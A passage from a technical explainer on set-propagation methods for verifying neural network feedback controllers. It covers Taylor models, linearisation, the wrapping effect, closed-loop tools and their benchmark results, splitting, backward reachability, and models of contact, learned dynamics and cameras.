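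When the check succeeds, the integral maps every curve in the tube p + I to a curve in the tube, so by Schauder's fixed-point theorem it maps some curve in the tube to itself. That curve satisfies the integral equation and is therefore a run of the plant. Since each starting state has only one run, this proves that the tube contains it.

The guess needs no justification, because a bad one can waste computing time but cannot make a false result pass. The very wide guess [−1, 1] maps into about [−0.33, 0.23] and passes, and repeating the calculation from this smaller interval narrows it further. The guess [−0.001, 0.001] fails because it maps into about [−0.0017, 0.0003], which extends outside it. When a guess fails, *DiffReach*, a recent tool for training and planning with neural networks, enlarges it and tries again (Shen and Chou, 2026, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning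 and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*).

The exact solution, x₀/(1 + x₀t), expands to x₀ − x₀²t + x₀³t² − …, so the polynomial is the first three terms of this series. Its actual error is −x₀⁴t³/(1 + x₀t), which lies between −0.00132 and 0, inside the validated interval. At the end of the step, the Taylor model gives the range [0.8245, 0.9929], about 2% wider than the true set.

### Limits on the step and the polynomial

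The containment check limits the length of a step. In the example, each check multiplies an error in the guess by up to 2 × 1.1 times the step length. For a step of 0.1 seconds this factor is 0.22, so the error shrinks. Beyond about 0.45 seconds the factor exceeds 1, and with this way of bounding the integral no guess passes, however wide, so the program must take shorter steps. On a 12-variable model of blood vessel growth, Chen and colleagues' method succeeded with a step of 10⁻⁸ time units but failed with larger ones. On a 5-variable model of a steam-engine governor, it found no valid error interval even with a step of 10⁻⁴.

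Raising the order of the polynomial does not always allow longer steps. The series for x₀/(1 + x₀t) converges only while x₀t is below 1. For x₀ = 1.1, no number of terms gives a good approximation at t = 1, although the true motion is smooth there.

Taylor approximations can also give very loose bounds when the set of states is wide. A Taylor series converges only within the distance from its centre to the nearest point, real or complex, where the function becomes infinite. Xie and Alanwar demonstrate this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], whose series around 0 converges only for |x| below 0.2. A degree-10 Taylor polynomial with its error bound gave an enclosure 3 × 10⁷ times wider than the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which approximates the function across the whole interval instead of near its centre, came within a factor of 1.3. Terms of this kind occur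 in models of damping and orbital gravity. When f is a polynomial, the choice between Taylor and Chebyshev makes no difference in their method.

Taylor models also become large as the number of state variables grows. A polynomial of degree 4 in 12 starting values and time can have 2,380 coefficients, and the model needs one polynomial per state variable. Shen and Chou restrict their polynomials to linear terms and, optionally, products of those terms with time. As a result, storage grows only with the square of the number of variables, and a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. However, the error interval has to cover the omitted terms.

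### Linear plants and linearisation

If the plant is linear, the program does not need to guess an error interval for a polynomial solution. For ẋ = Ax, where A is a matrix, the state after a step of length δ is exactly e^(Aδ) times the state before it. The matrix exponential e^(Aδ) is the sum of the series 1 + Aδ + (Aδ)²/2 + …, with the identity matrix in place of 1. If the plant also has a bounded input, the segments of the flowpipe follow the rule

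Ωₖ = e^(Aδ) Ωₖ₋₁ ⊕ V.

V encloses everything the input can add during one step, and ⊕ adds each member of one set to each member of the other. The first segment must cover all times from 0 to δ, and the rule extends that coverage to later steps. A zonotope passes through the matrix multiplication exactly, as it does through an affine layer of a network. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that set propagation has handled linear systems with more than a billion state variables, but nonlinear systems with only tens.

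CORA can apply the same machinery to a nonlinear plant by linearising it. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (2020) gives the underlying formula, in which f equals its linear approximation at a chosen point plus a Lagrange remainder. This remainder depends on the second derivatives of f and the squared distance from the point. For the drag example, expanding around 0.95 gives

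−x² = 0.9025 − 1.9x − (x − 0.95)².

The interval method has already shown that x stays within [0.779, 1.1] during the step, so the last term lies between −0.03 and 0. The program replaces it by an unknown input w with those limits:

ẋ = 0.9025 − 1.9x + w.

Every run of the true plant is also a run of this linear plant for some choice of w. Solving the linear equation gives the interval [0.8237, 0.9919] at the end of the step, which is about as tight as the Taylor model's. Linearisation in effect turns a deterministic plant into one with a bounded disturbance, so the calculation already includes this kind of uncertainty.

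The error term grows with the square of the distance from the expansion point, so doubling the region's width quadruples the error. According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, Althoff and colleagues control this error by splitting the set. CORA can also reduce it by keeping higher-order terms and using polynomial zonotopes.

### Interval embedding systems

A plant is monotone if raising any starting value never lowers any later value. For such a plant, two ordinary runs, one from the lowest corner of a starting box and one from the highest, bound every run that starts inside the box. Embedding systems, which immrax uses, extend this idea to plants that are not monotone.

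The program represents the reachable states by a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each variable, and calculates how fast each face must move to keep every run inside. A run can leave through a face only from a state on that face. A lower limit must therefore change at a rate no greater than the smallest rate of change of its variable among the states on its face, and an upper limit at a rate no less than the largest. These rates give a system of differential equations for the limits, with twice as many variables as the plant. Jafarpour and colleagues use a single trajectory of this larger system to enclose all runs of the closed loop.

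With one state variable, each face of the box is a single point. In the drag example, each limit evolves separately under −x², so the method gives the exact set [0.8257, 0.9910]. With more variables, the program needs bounds on f over an entire face, which may be loose. The guarantee applies to the exact trajectory of the larger system, so a rigorous proof must account for numerical error in computing it.

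One trajectory takes little time to compute, so a large starting set can be divided into many smaller boxes. *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) implements the method so that a graphics processor can analyse these boxes in parallel. But a box contains no information about how one state variable depends on another, which can make the enclosure grow even when the equations are simple.

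### The wrapping effect

Moore's classical example is the plant ẋ = y, ẏ = −x, which rotates every set of states around the origin without changing its size or shape. Suppose a program represents sets only by upright boxes and takes steps that rotate them by 45 degrees. A square with sides of length 1 becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond has sides of length √2. The next step rotates this whole box, including the corners outside the diamond, so its sides grow by another factor of √2. After eight steps, or one full turn, the true set is back where it started at its original size, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long.

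This growth, known as the wrapping effect, would occur even with perfect arithmetic and an exact solution for each step. Shorter steps do not prevent it. With steps of 10 degrees, the box becomes about 200 times as wide in one turn, because the program encloses the set in a new box more often. As the steps approach zero, the factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535. An embedding system that tracks x and y directly gives the same factor, since it maintains an upright box at every moment.

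A zonotope or a Taylor model can represent the rotated square exactly, so wrapping affects only the error intervals, but these can still grow. When Neher and colleagues follow a two-variable plant for two steps of 0.1, the width of one variable's error interval grows from 0.00013 to 0.00028. They warn that in the simplest Taylor-model method the intervals often grow exponentially and the computation breaks down early.

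One remedy is to enclose the errors in a slanted box, or parallelepiped, that moves with the flow. This works for a rotation, but a flow that stretches some directions much more than others flattens the parallelepiped until the calculation becomes unstable. Lohner's QR method instead uses a rectangular box aligned with the parallelepiped's longest edge. Berz and Makino developed similar techniques for Taylor models. One of them, shrink wrapping, enlarges the polynomial slightly until it also covers the error interval. In one of Neher and colleagues' examples, an enlargement of 11% absorbs errors of ±0.2 and ±0.1. Shrink wrapping has the same weakness as the parallelepiped method, so Berz and Makino added a change of coordinates, called preconditioning, to keep the calculation stable.

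### What the algorithms require of f

The methods need different information about the plant and give enclosures of different widths on the drag example. The true width after 0.1 seconds is 0.165.

| Method | Information about f | Width after 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's interval method | Formulas for f and its derivatives that accept intervals | 0.249 |
| Taylor model | A formula built from operations that accept Taylor models | 0.168 |
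| Linearisation | Values and first derivatives at one point, and bounds on second derivatives over a region | 0.168 |
| Embedding system | Bounds on f over each face of a box | 0.165 |
| Matrix exponential | The matrices of a linear plant and limits on its inputs | Not applicable |

In every row, the program needs information about f over a whole set. Values of f at individual states leave the other states in the set unchecked, as test runs do. With a formula for f, the program can cover the whole set by replacing each operation with a version that works on sets. The need for information over a whole set partly explains the survey's phrase "specific formats". It also explains why a simulator that only returns the next state is not enough by itself.

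The plant's equations can include a fairly wide range of operations. Chen and colleagues explain that Taylor models support addition, multiplication, square roots, sines, cosines, exponentials and logarithms, as well as division if the denominator cannot be zero. A particular tool may support fewer. For example, the implementation in their paper accepted only polynomial equations.

The formula must also be sufficiently smooth. These methods generally assume that f is locally Lipschitz, which means that, near any state, f changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. This ensures that each starting state has a single run, at least for a short time. A Taylor model of order k also requires continuous derivatives up to that order, and linearisation with a Lagrange remainder requires second derivatives. Software can compute these derivatives from the formula.

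The program needs numbers for the constants in f, such as masses and drag coefficients. If a constant is uncertain, the user can give an interval and treat the constant as another state variable that never changes. The proof then covers every value in that interval, but it doesn't apply if the true value lies outside it.

The user also has to choose settings for the algorithm. In Flow*, a tool based on Taylor models, these include the step size, the order of the polynomials and the first guess for the error interval (Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám, _Flow* 1.2_). Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that different settings lead to vastly different computation times and enclosure widths.

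## How errors grow when network and plant are analysed together

In each control period, a closed-loop tool encloses the network's commands, then the plant's motion, and uses the result as the starting set for the next period. The enclosure can grow without limit even when both calculations are as tight as possible, because the tool may pass the network's bounds to the plant calculation without recording which command belongs to which state.

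### Exact bounds on the command, loose bounds on the state

In the running example, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of the command, [−1, 1], for starting states in [−1, 1]. But the range alone does not rule out x = 1 with u = 1, so the plant calculation encloses the next state, 1.2x + u, in [−2.2, 2.2], although the true set is [−0.2, 0.2].

A better network verifier could not improve this result, because the range of u is already exact. The controller u = +x has the same range on these states, and with it the plant does reach 2.2. A calculation that uses only the range must be correct for both controllers, so it cannot distinguish the stabilising controller from the destabilising one.

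The error compounds because each step starts from the previous step's enclosure. The table gives the radius (half the width) of the enclosure over five steps. In the zonotope row, the tool encloses the command as u = −x ± 0.5 on [−1, 1], scales this to the current interval, and encloses the resulting states in a new interval after each step.

| Enclosure of the command | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
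|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 2.2 | 4.84 | 10.6 | 23.4 | 51.5 |
| Zonotope | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.343 | 0.240 | 0.168 |
| True set | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.0016 | 0.00032 |

If states with |x| ≥ 1.5 are unsafe, the interval tool returns "unknown" at the first step. The zonotope tool proves all five steps safe, even though its bounds on u are 1.5 times as wide. Its radius shrinks at every step, but the final radius is still 525 times the true one. Starting from a fresh interval loses no precision here because the plant has only one state variable. With several variables, it would discard the links between them and cause the wrapping effect.

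The model in this example is exact and deterministic, so the failure comes entirely from the analysis.

### How successive tools kept the link

Weiming Xiang and Taylor Johnson's *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* alternates between network and plant as described above. Their program divides the network's input set into small boxes and uses linear programming to enclose the commands the network can output over all of them. An existing reachability program for the plant then takes this estimated set as input. Smaller boxes tighten the estimate, but the set of commands alone does not show which states produced which commands.

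Verisig instead rewrites the network as a hybrid system, a model that switches between differential equations, so that a program built for plants can analyse the whole loop. A sigmoid neuron σ(z) fits this form because the function g(t) = σ(zt) starts at ½, obeys the equation ġ = z·g(1 − g), and equals σ(z) at t = 1. A Taylor-model program can solve this equation and express the neuron's output in terms of the earlier variables.

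Sherlock and ReachNN replace the network by a polynomial in the state plus an error bound, N(x) = p(x) ± e. The polynomial can be substituted into the plant's equations, where it can cancel against other terms. In the running example, p(x) = −x would fit the network exactly, and the next state would be 0.2x. Sherlock first computed the output range of ReLU networks by mixed-integer optimisation, and later versions fitted polynomials by regression. *ReachNN* (2019) uses Bernstein polynomials built from the network's values on a grid of points.

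A program can guarantee e by comparing p with N at sample points and adding an allowance for how much they could differ between those points. With m samples per state variable, n variables need mⁿ samples, so these early methods could handle only a few variables.

Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express avoid this by approximating one neuron at a time. An activation function has one input, so the number of samples per neuron does not depend on the number of state variables. Each tool begins with a Taylor model of the current state, written in terms of the starting state. At each layer, it applies the weights, finds the range of each neuron's input, approximates the activation function by a polynomial on that range, and substitutes the input's Taylor model into the activation function's. Verisig 2.0 requires differentiable activation functions such as tanh, while POLAR-Express also accepts ReLU.

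For ReLU, POLAR-Express needs no samples to bound the error. The quadratic Bernstein polynomial for ReLU on [−1, 1] is (z + 1)²/4. It lies on or above ReLU everywhere, and the gap is largest at z = 0, where it is ¼. Moving the polynomial down by half of this gap gives

ReLU(z) = (z + 1)²/4 − ⅛ ± ⅛.

When the program subtracts one neuron from the other, the squares cancel and leave u = −x ± ¼. The next state is 0.2x ± ¼, with radius 0.45. If the tool again starts each step from a new interval, the radius after five steps is 0.018, about a ninth of the radius the zonotope gives.

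However, a Taylor model can lose the link between terms that come from its own error interval. Suppose the tool keeps the starting state x₀ as its variable. After one step the state is 0.2x₀ + I, where I = [−¼, ¼]. At the next step, this error enters the plant once directly, as 1.2I, and once through the network, as −I. The two contributions come from the same error and should add to 0.2I. Ordinary interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives 2.2I, the same factor as in the first row of the table. Wang and colleagues reduce such losses within the network by storing each layer's error interval with the matrices that later layers apply to it, and computing a numerical interval only at the end. The extra computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

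JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it must convert between them in every control period. CORA can use polynomial zonotopes for both, which avoids the conversion and lets command and state share variables. Wang and colleagues nevertheless group both tools with those that pass on only ranges, because neither expresses the current state as a function of the starting state. This grouping obscures a difference that matters in the running example, where the useful link is between the command and the *current* state.

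CROWN-Reach inserts CROWN's linear bounds on the network into the Taylor models that Flow* computes for the plant. Shen and Chou explain how such a combination can work. They found that ordinary Taylor models of degree one gave very loose bounds when passed through a network, and that higher degrees required too much computation. CROWN's backward substitution often gives much tighter linear bounds with moderately more computation. Shen and Chou require the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so the network's output has the form Ax + b plus an interval, which is a Taylor model of degree one. CROWN also takes a box as input, whereas a Taylor model generally describes a slanted set. They therefore rewrite the network so that its inputs are the Taylor model's own variables, which range over a box.

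If the plant moves in discrete steps, a tool can bound network and plant in one calculation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, treats the whole map from x to f(x, N(x)) as a single computation graph and bounds its output directly. In the example, the upper bound on the next state is

x⁺ ≤ ½ + (0.7 − α)x,

where α is the adjustable slope of the lower line under each ReLU. With α = 0.7 the x terms cancel, and the bound is ½ for every starting state. The lower bound is −½ by the same argument, so the radius is 0.5 after one step and 0.031 after five. With α = 0, the best slope for the range of u alone, the enclosure grows instead, to a radius of 2.5 after five steps.

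The best polynomial for a neuron likewise depends on the calculations that follow. Wang and colleagues point out that the polynomial with the smaller error at a neuron can produce the larger error after substitution. POLAR-Express therefore tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps the one that gives the tighter result after substitution.

### POLAR-Express against other tools

Wang and colleagues tested how much the link between state and command matters by building a baseline from two strong tools, α,β-CROWN for the network and Flow* for the plant, and passing only the range of the command between them. The main experiment had 29 cases, 25 of which used networks with two to four inputs. The baseline settled two cases, both by disproving the property. POLAR-Express settled all 29, proving 25 properties and disproving four. On the smallest benchmark, with two inputs and two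 hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons, POLAR-Express needed less than a second, while the baseline ran for 230 seconds and returned "unknown". α,β-CROWN is fast, so it cannot account for most of that time. A wide range of commands gives Flow* a wide set to follow, which slows down every later step.

The larger cases separate the other tools more clearly. Times in the table are for successful proofs.

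| Benchmark | Controller inputs | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | α,β-CROWN + Flow* | JuliaReach | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 2.8 s | 1,980 s | Unknown | Unknown | 3.7 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 6 | 45.5 s | Unknown | Unknown | 37.3 s | 33.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 8.6 s | Unknown | Unknown | 19.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 529 s | Failed in step 1 | Failed after 3 steps | Enclosure exploded after 25 steps | Enclosure missed simulated runs |

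In another test, on a quadrotor whose network chooses from a fixed list of commands, POLAR-Express took 13 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 961 seconds. The baseline stopped after three hours without a result.

POLAR-Express's developers ran these comparisons and tuned each tool's settings for each benchmark, but they knew their own tool best. They also timed JuliaReach's first run, which includes a long start-up time that its default setup leaves out. CORA's quadrotor result was unsound because its computed sets did not contain all the simulated runs, and the same problem appeared on one of the small benchmarks. The figures date from 2023, and the tools have changed since.

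Wang and colleagues attribute POLAR-Express's success to its Taylor models, which express the current state as a function of the starting state. The table supports this only partly. Verisig 2.0 has the same feature but proved only one of the four larger cases, while CORA lacks it and proved three. The baseline results are stronger evidence for a narrower conclusion, that good bounds on the network help little if the program analysing the plant receives only a range.

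CROWN-Reach offers some further support. It also builds on CROWN and Flow*, but joins them symbolically. In the 2026 competition it verified a cruise-control benchmark in 2.9 seconds and an attitude-control benchmark in 3.2 seconds, according to Sasaki and colleagues. The baseline had failed on both kinds of problem, after 1,806 and 583 seconds respectively. The improvement cannot be attributed to the symbolic link alone, because the machines were different, the starting sets may have differed, and CROWN-Reach can also split starting sets.

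### Splitting the starting set

A tool can also reduce the loss by cutting the starting set into pieces and analysing each separately. In the running example, a single cut at 0 makes the zonotope analysis exact, as it did for star sets. The half [0, 1] leads to [0, 0.2], which is still on the positive side, so the analysis stays exact at every later step. The same is true of the other half.

The interval method needs more than one cut. On [0, 1] it bounds u within [−1, 0], but it can still combine x = 1 with u = 0, which gives 1.2. With N equal pieces, including a cut at 0, the radius after one step is 0.2 + 2/N, so 20 pieces give 0.3 and 200 pieces give 0.21. Each piece limits the states that the tool can combine with a given command, so small enough pieces capture the link between state and command to any desired precision.

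The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables that need cutting. Cutting each of six variables into 20 intervals gives 64 million pieces, and doing the same with twelve variables gives about 4 × 10¹⁵. The pieces are independent, so a computer can analyse many at once, but parallel hardware reduces the running time only by a fixed factor, and the exponential growth remains.

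Tools avoid most of this computation by cutting some variables more finely than others. In the 2026 quadrotor benchmark, which has six uncertain starting values, CROWN-Reach cut the range of each of the three positions into eight parts and that of one velocity into two, and left the other two velocities whole. The resulting 1,024 pieces took 3,466 seconds to analyse. CORA verified the same benchmark in 33 seconds, so a tighter representation can sometimes make many cuts unnecessary.

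The controller also affects how many pieces a tool needs. TORA is a benchmark in which a rotating arm steadies a cart on a spring. JuliaReach needed 240 boxes and 66 seconds to verify the ReLU controller for TORA, as Sasaki and colleagues report. It verified two other TORA controllers, with sigmoid and tanh outputs, without splitting, in less than 0.2 seconds each. Those two had a different specification and a shorter time horizon, so the activation function is not the only possible reason for the difference.

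A program can also split the starting set recursively, as in branch and bound, dividing a piece only if the proof for it fails. The user then does not have to choose a grid in advance, but the number of pieces is still exponential in the worst case.

### Working from both ends

Errors accumulate with the number of steps, so a tool can limit them by computing forward from the starting states for only part of the time and backward from the goal or the unsafe set for the rest. Suppose the goal in the example is [−0.1, 0.1]. The true loop multiplies the state by 0.2, so every state in [−0.5, 0.5] reaches the goal one step later. The zonotope enclosure has a radius of 0.49 after two steps, so it fits inside that interval, and every run is therefore in the goal at step three. Forward analysis alone would need seven steps before its enclosure fitted inside the goal.

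*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to discrete-time nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers. Each kind of property needs a different backward set. To prove that every run reaches the goal, the program computes a set that lies inside the true backward set, so that it contains only states that *must* reach the goal. The forward enclosure must lie entirely inside this computed set. To prove that no run becomes unsafe, the program computes a set that encloses the true backward set, so that it contains every state that *may* reach the unsafe region. The forward enclosure must not touch this set.

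Both backward sets are harder to compute than a forward enclosure, because the verifier must find the inputs that lead to given outputs. For the outer set, it encodes the network and an enclosure of the plant as a mixed-integer program and finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which a run could enter the target. It first searches the whole operating region, where the enclosures of the plant's equations are loose. It then shrinks the region to these limits, recomputes the enclosures and searches again. On an attitude-control benchmark, this made the outer set over 2,900 times smaller in volume than the one from an earlier method. With six state variables, that corresponds to a factor of about 3.8 in each direction.

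For the inner set, the most successful variant samples states from the outer set and keeps those from which every run ends in the target. It then searches for a large box inside the region these samples span, and accepts the box only if a forward analysis of the whole box ends inside the target. The method uses the samples only to choose a candidate box, so they do not affect soundness.

FABRIC's results vary by benchmark. Forward analysis proves both properties in one run, while FABRIC needs one run for each, so the table gives the total time for FABRIC's two runs.

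| Benchmark (largest network) | State variables | Forward only | FABRIC, both properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 3.3 s | 25.6 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 2,928 s | 793 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 7,223 s | 14,841 s |

On the unicycle, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis across the three network sizes, although it worked backward for only the last three of 50 steps. On TORA, the backward analysis took longer than the whole forward proof. On attitude control, FABRIC saved time on the safety property but lost more time on the goal property, because certifying inner sets in six dimensions was slow. The attitude result is discouraging because problems with more state variables are the ones that most need a remedy. Akinwande and colleagues expect the inner sets to remain sensitive to dimension.

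The forward method in these tests preserves more of the dependencies between variables than a tool that encloses the states in a box after every step. It can encode up to ten steps in one mixed-integer program, which ties each intermediate state to its command and to the next state. The results are tight but take a lot of computation. FABRIC's speed-ups apply to this kind of analysis and may not carry over to zonotopes or Taylor models.

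### Training controllers that are easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same commands and still differ in how easy they are to verify. On the states [−1, 1], the network

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1)

also outputs −x. Its single neuron is active on the whole interval, so a zonotope passes through without any error, and the enclosure of the next state is exactly [−0.2, 0.2]. The original two-neuron controller needed a cut at 0 to achieve this. An engineer who can still choose the weights may therefore be able to remove much of the difficulty before verification begins.

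The navigation benchmark in the 2026 competition tests this directly. A simplified robot starts near the point (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle, and must be in a goal region around the origin after six seconds. It has four state variables, but only its two position coordinates are uncertain at the start. The benchmark includes two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. The other was trained by representing the uncertainty about each state as a set and updating the weights using the whole set.

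| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s, with recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s, 640 pieces | 22.5 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result reported | 32.6 s, 225 pieces |

CORA was about 180 times as fast on the set-trained controller, and CROWN-Reach was six times as fast. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller. These three tools are quite different, yet all of them benefited, which suggests that the training improved the controller in general rather than just adapting it to one method's weaknesses. The time for immrax is not directly comparable because immrax assumes continuous feedback.

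This comparison covers one task and one pair of networks, so it cannot show how large the benefit usually is. Sasaki and colleagues do not report whether the set-trained controller drives less efficiently or took longer to train. A network that has learned to give similar commands for nearby states may respond less sharply when a sharp response is useful. Retraining also does not help someone who must verify a finished controller without changing it.

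Training can also include the closed loop. Both immrax and DiffReach (Shen and Chou) can calculate how the computed reachable set changes when a weight changes. Training can then adjust the weights to shrink the set or move it away from an obstacle, just as ordinary training adjusts them to reduce an error. Each update requires a reachability calculation, so the method has to be fast, even if that makes it less precise than the one used for the final proof.

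Backward sets can also guide training. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) compute a chain of zonotopes along a planned route. Every state in one zonotope has a permitted command that moves the system into the next, whatever value the bounded disturbance takes. They then train a network to steer the system towards the centre of the next zonotope.

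The chain guarantees that a suitable command exists, but the trained network may not choose it. Xu and colleagues therefore check the finished controller with conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a guarantee from sampled runs. This bounds the probability of failure but does not rule failure out, so a set-propagation proof of the trained network would still be a separate step. They call reachability analysis "relatively underexplored" in training compared with verification.

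## What form the plant model must take

Set propagation is sound only if it can bound the plant's equations f over every set it encounters. The methods described so far derive that bound from a formula, but for many robots, engineers have only a simulator or recordings of earlier runs.

A known Lipschitz constant can replace the formula. This is a number L such that two outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. Suppose that the closed loop in the running example, x⁺ = 0.2x, is a black box, so a program can run it from any state but cannot look inside. Runs from −1, 0 and 1 return −0.2, 0 and 0.2. These results do not exclude a fault at x = 0.37 that sends the state to 5. A Lipschitz constant does exclude it if L is small enough. Between neighbouring test points a and b with outputs φ(a) and φ(b), no output can be lower than

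(φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2.

An engineer who knows only that the plant multiplies x by 1.2 and that the controller's slope never exceeds 1 in size can use L = 2.2. Three test points then give a lower bound of −1.2, and 21 evenly spaced points give −0.3, close to the true minimum of −0.2. As with any grid, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. The engineer also needs a source for L, which in this example was partial knowledge of the formula.

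### Contact and switching

When a foot lands or a gripper touches a box, the equations of motion change abruptly. Engineers model such machines as hybrid systems, with a separate differential equation for each mode, conditions for switching between modes, and a rule for how the state changes at a switch. Set-propagation tools accept hybrid models, and Chen and colleagues designed their Taylor-model method for them from the start. Contact is still difficult, mainly because it splits the reachable set.

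A falling ball illustrates the problem. It starts at rest at a height between 0.95 and 1.05 metres and loses a fifth of its speed when it bounces. It bounces after 0.440 seconds from the lowest height and after 0.463 seconds from the highest. At 0.45 seconds, a ball that started above 0.992 metres is still falling, at 4.41 metres per second, while one that started lower is already rising, at about 3.4 or 3.5 metres per second. Any convex set that contains both groups also contains balls that are motionless a few centimetres above the floor, which no run produces, so the program has to follow two sets.

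After 0.463 seconds every ball has bounced, so the program can merge the sets again. When a gripper pushes a box, the program may never be able to merge them. If the gripper's position is uncertain by a centimetre, it may hit the box in some runs and pass beside it in others, and the box ends up in different places. Ten such events in a row, with two outcomes each, can leave 1,024 sets. Friction adds more cases. In a two-dimensional model, a contact point can be open, sticking, sliding left or sliding right, so four contact points have 256 combinations. Each switch also reduces precision, because the program must enclose the part of the flowpipe that meets the switching condition.

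An engineer can avoid the jump by modelling the floor as a stiff spring. The spring pushes with force k·ReLU(−h), where h is the ball's height and k is the stiffness, so a program can bound the force the same way it bounds a neuron. But for a one-kilogram ball and a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, a simple interval version of the containment check used for Taylor models passes only for time steps below about 3 milliseconds. The proof also depends on the stiffness, which may be hard to measure.

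The usual models of the quadrotors and simplified cars mentioned in the survey do not involve making and breaking contact, so successful verification on them is weak evidence that the methods would work for walking or manipulation.

### Learned dynamics

If no formula exists, an engineer can train a neural network f̂ to predict the next state from the current state and command. The program can bound this network with the same methods it uses for the controller, or treat both as one computation graph. Shen and Chou's DiffReach works with learned dynamics, and they have tested it on hardware. The requirement is therefore less restrictive than the survey's wording suggests, because anyone who can record enough runs can produce a model that the tools accept.

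The proof concerns f̂, and it applies to the machine only if the engineer can also bound the network's error. If the real next state differs from the prediction by at most δ everywhere in some region, the program can widen the enclosure by δ at every step. In the running example, an enclosure of radius r then becomes one of radius 0.2r + δ, and the radius settles at 1.25δ, so a small error widens the enclosure only slightly.

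The error bound must hold at every state in the region, and the enclosure must never leave the region. A low average error on recorded runs guarantees neither, especially since enclosures include states that the machine never visits and for which the engineer may have no recordings. Training a network therefore produces a plant model in the required format but does not ensure that the model is accurate enough.

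### Cameras

For a controller that relies on a camera, the loop also needs a model of the camera. The command is u = N(h(x, ξ)), where h is the camera and ξ stands for everything besides the state x that affects the image, such as lighting and weather. No formula gives the pixels of a real scene. The set of permitted inputs is also hard to define, because an engineer would have to specify every combination of pixel values that looks like a runway, for example.

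In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues studied a controller that steers a taxiing light aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. They replaced the camera with a neural network. The state consists of the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The controller estimates p and θ from a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels and sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

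The researchers recorded 10,000 images in a flight simulator, along 200 metres of one runway, and used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the recorded ones. The generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, which account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Most verification tools required plain networks with piecewise linear activations, so the researchers trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate the generator. Connecting this network's output to the controller's input produced a single network with four inputs, in which the 128 pixels are a hidden layer.

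Katz and colleagues divided the state space into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all latent values. They used these angles to determine which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. For initial heading errors of up to 10 degrees, the computed reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre line and stays there.

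The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. To judge how much this leaves out, the researchers computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. This helps compare generators, but it cannot detect images that are missing from the training data, such as those taken in other weather. After the researchers found odd images near the edges of the latent range in the first verification results, they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed those images from the proof. They report that this hardly affected the distances.

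The controller in this study updated its command once per second. Faster control usually performs better, but it is harder to verify because the program rounds the reachable set up to whole cells at every update. If the grid spans the 22 metres covered by the training images, a cell is about 17 centimetres wide. With 100 updates per second and a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft moves sideways less than a centimetre per update, yet the computed set can grow by a whole cell. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) measured this effect on the same aircraft and camera model and developed a method for a controller that acts continuously.

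| Control frequency | Share of the state space verified to stay on the runway |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous, new method | 84% |
| Continuous, with error limits widened by 10% | 83% |

The new method replaces the generator and controller in each cell with a linear function of the state plus an error interval. CORA can then analyse the aircraft's motion without any control periods. The program simulates runs from the cell to estimate where the aircraft might go, fits the linear function on a somewhat larger region, and checks that the computed reachable set stays inside that region. If the set leaves the region, the program enlarges the region and repeats the calculation.

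The proof also requires that the error intervals cover every output of the network. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used α,β-CROWN and nnenum to check this, but for about 80% of the cells neither tool could prove or refute it, even when α,β-CROWN had 12 hours. In a few other cells, the tools found outputs that exceeded the interval bounds by about 5%. The researchers widened all the intervals by 10% and obtained similar results. The 83% in the table therefore depends on intervals that the tools could not confirm for most cells. Modeling the camera as a network makes it possible to state the coverage requirement precisely, but existing tools may still be unable to check it.

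More recent studies disagree about what the camera model should contain. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that latent variables harm verification. Because these variables have no physical meaning, nobody knows what range they should have, and a wide range produces many images that the real camera never would. Their model omits latent variables and generates exactly one 96-by-96-pixel image for each state. In training, they penalise errors most heavily in pixels that influence the controller, and also penalise any difference between the controller's commands for the real and generated images.

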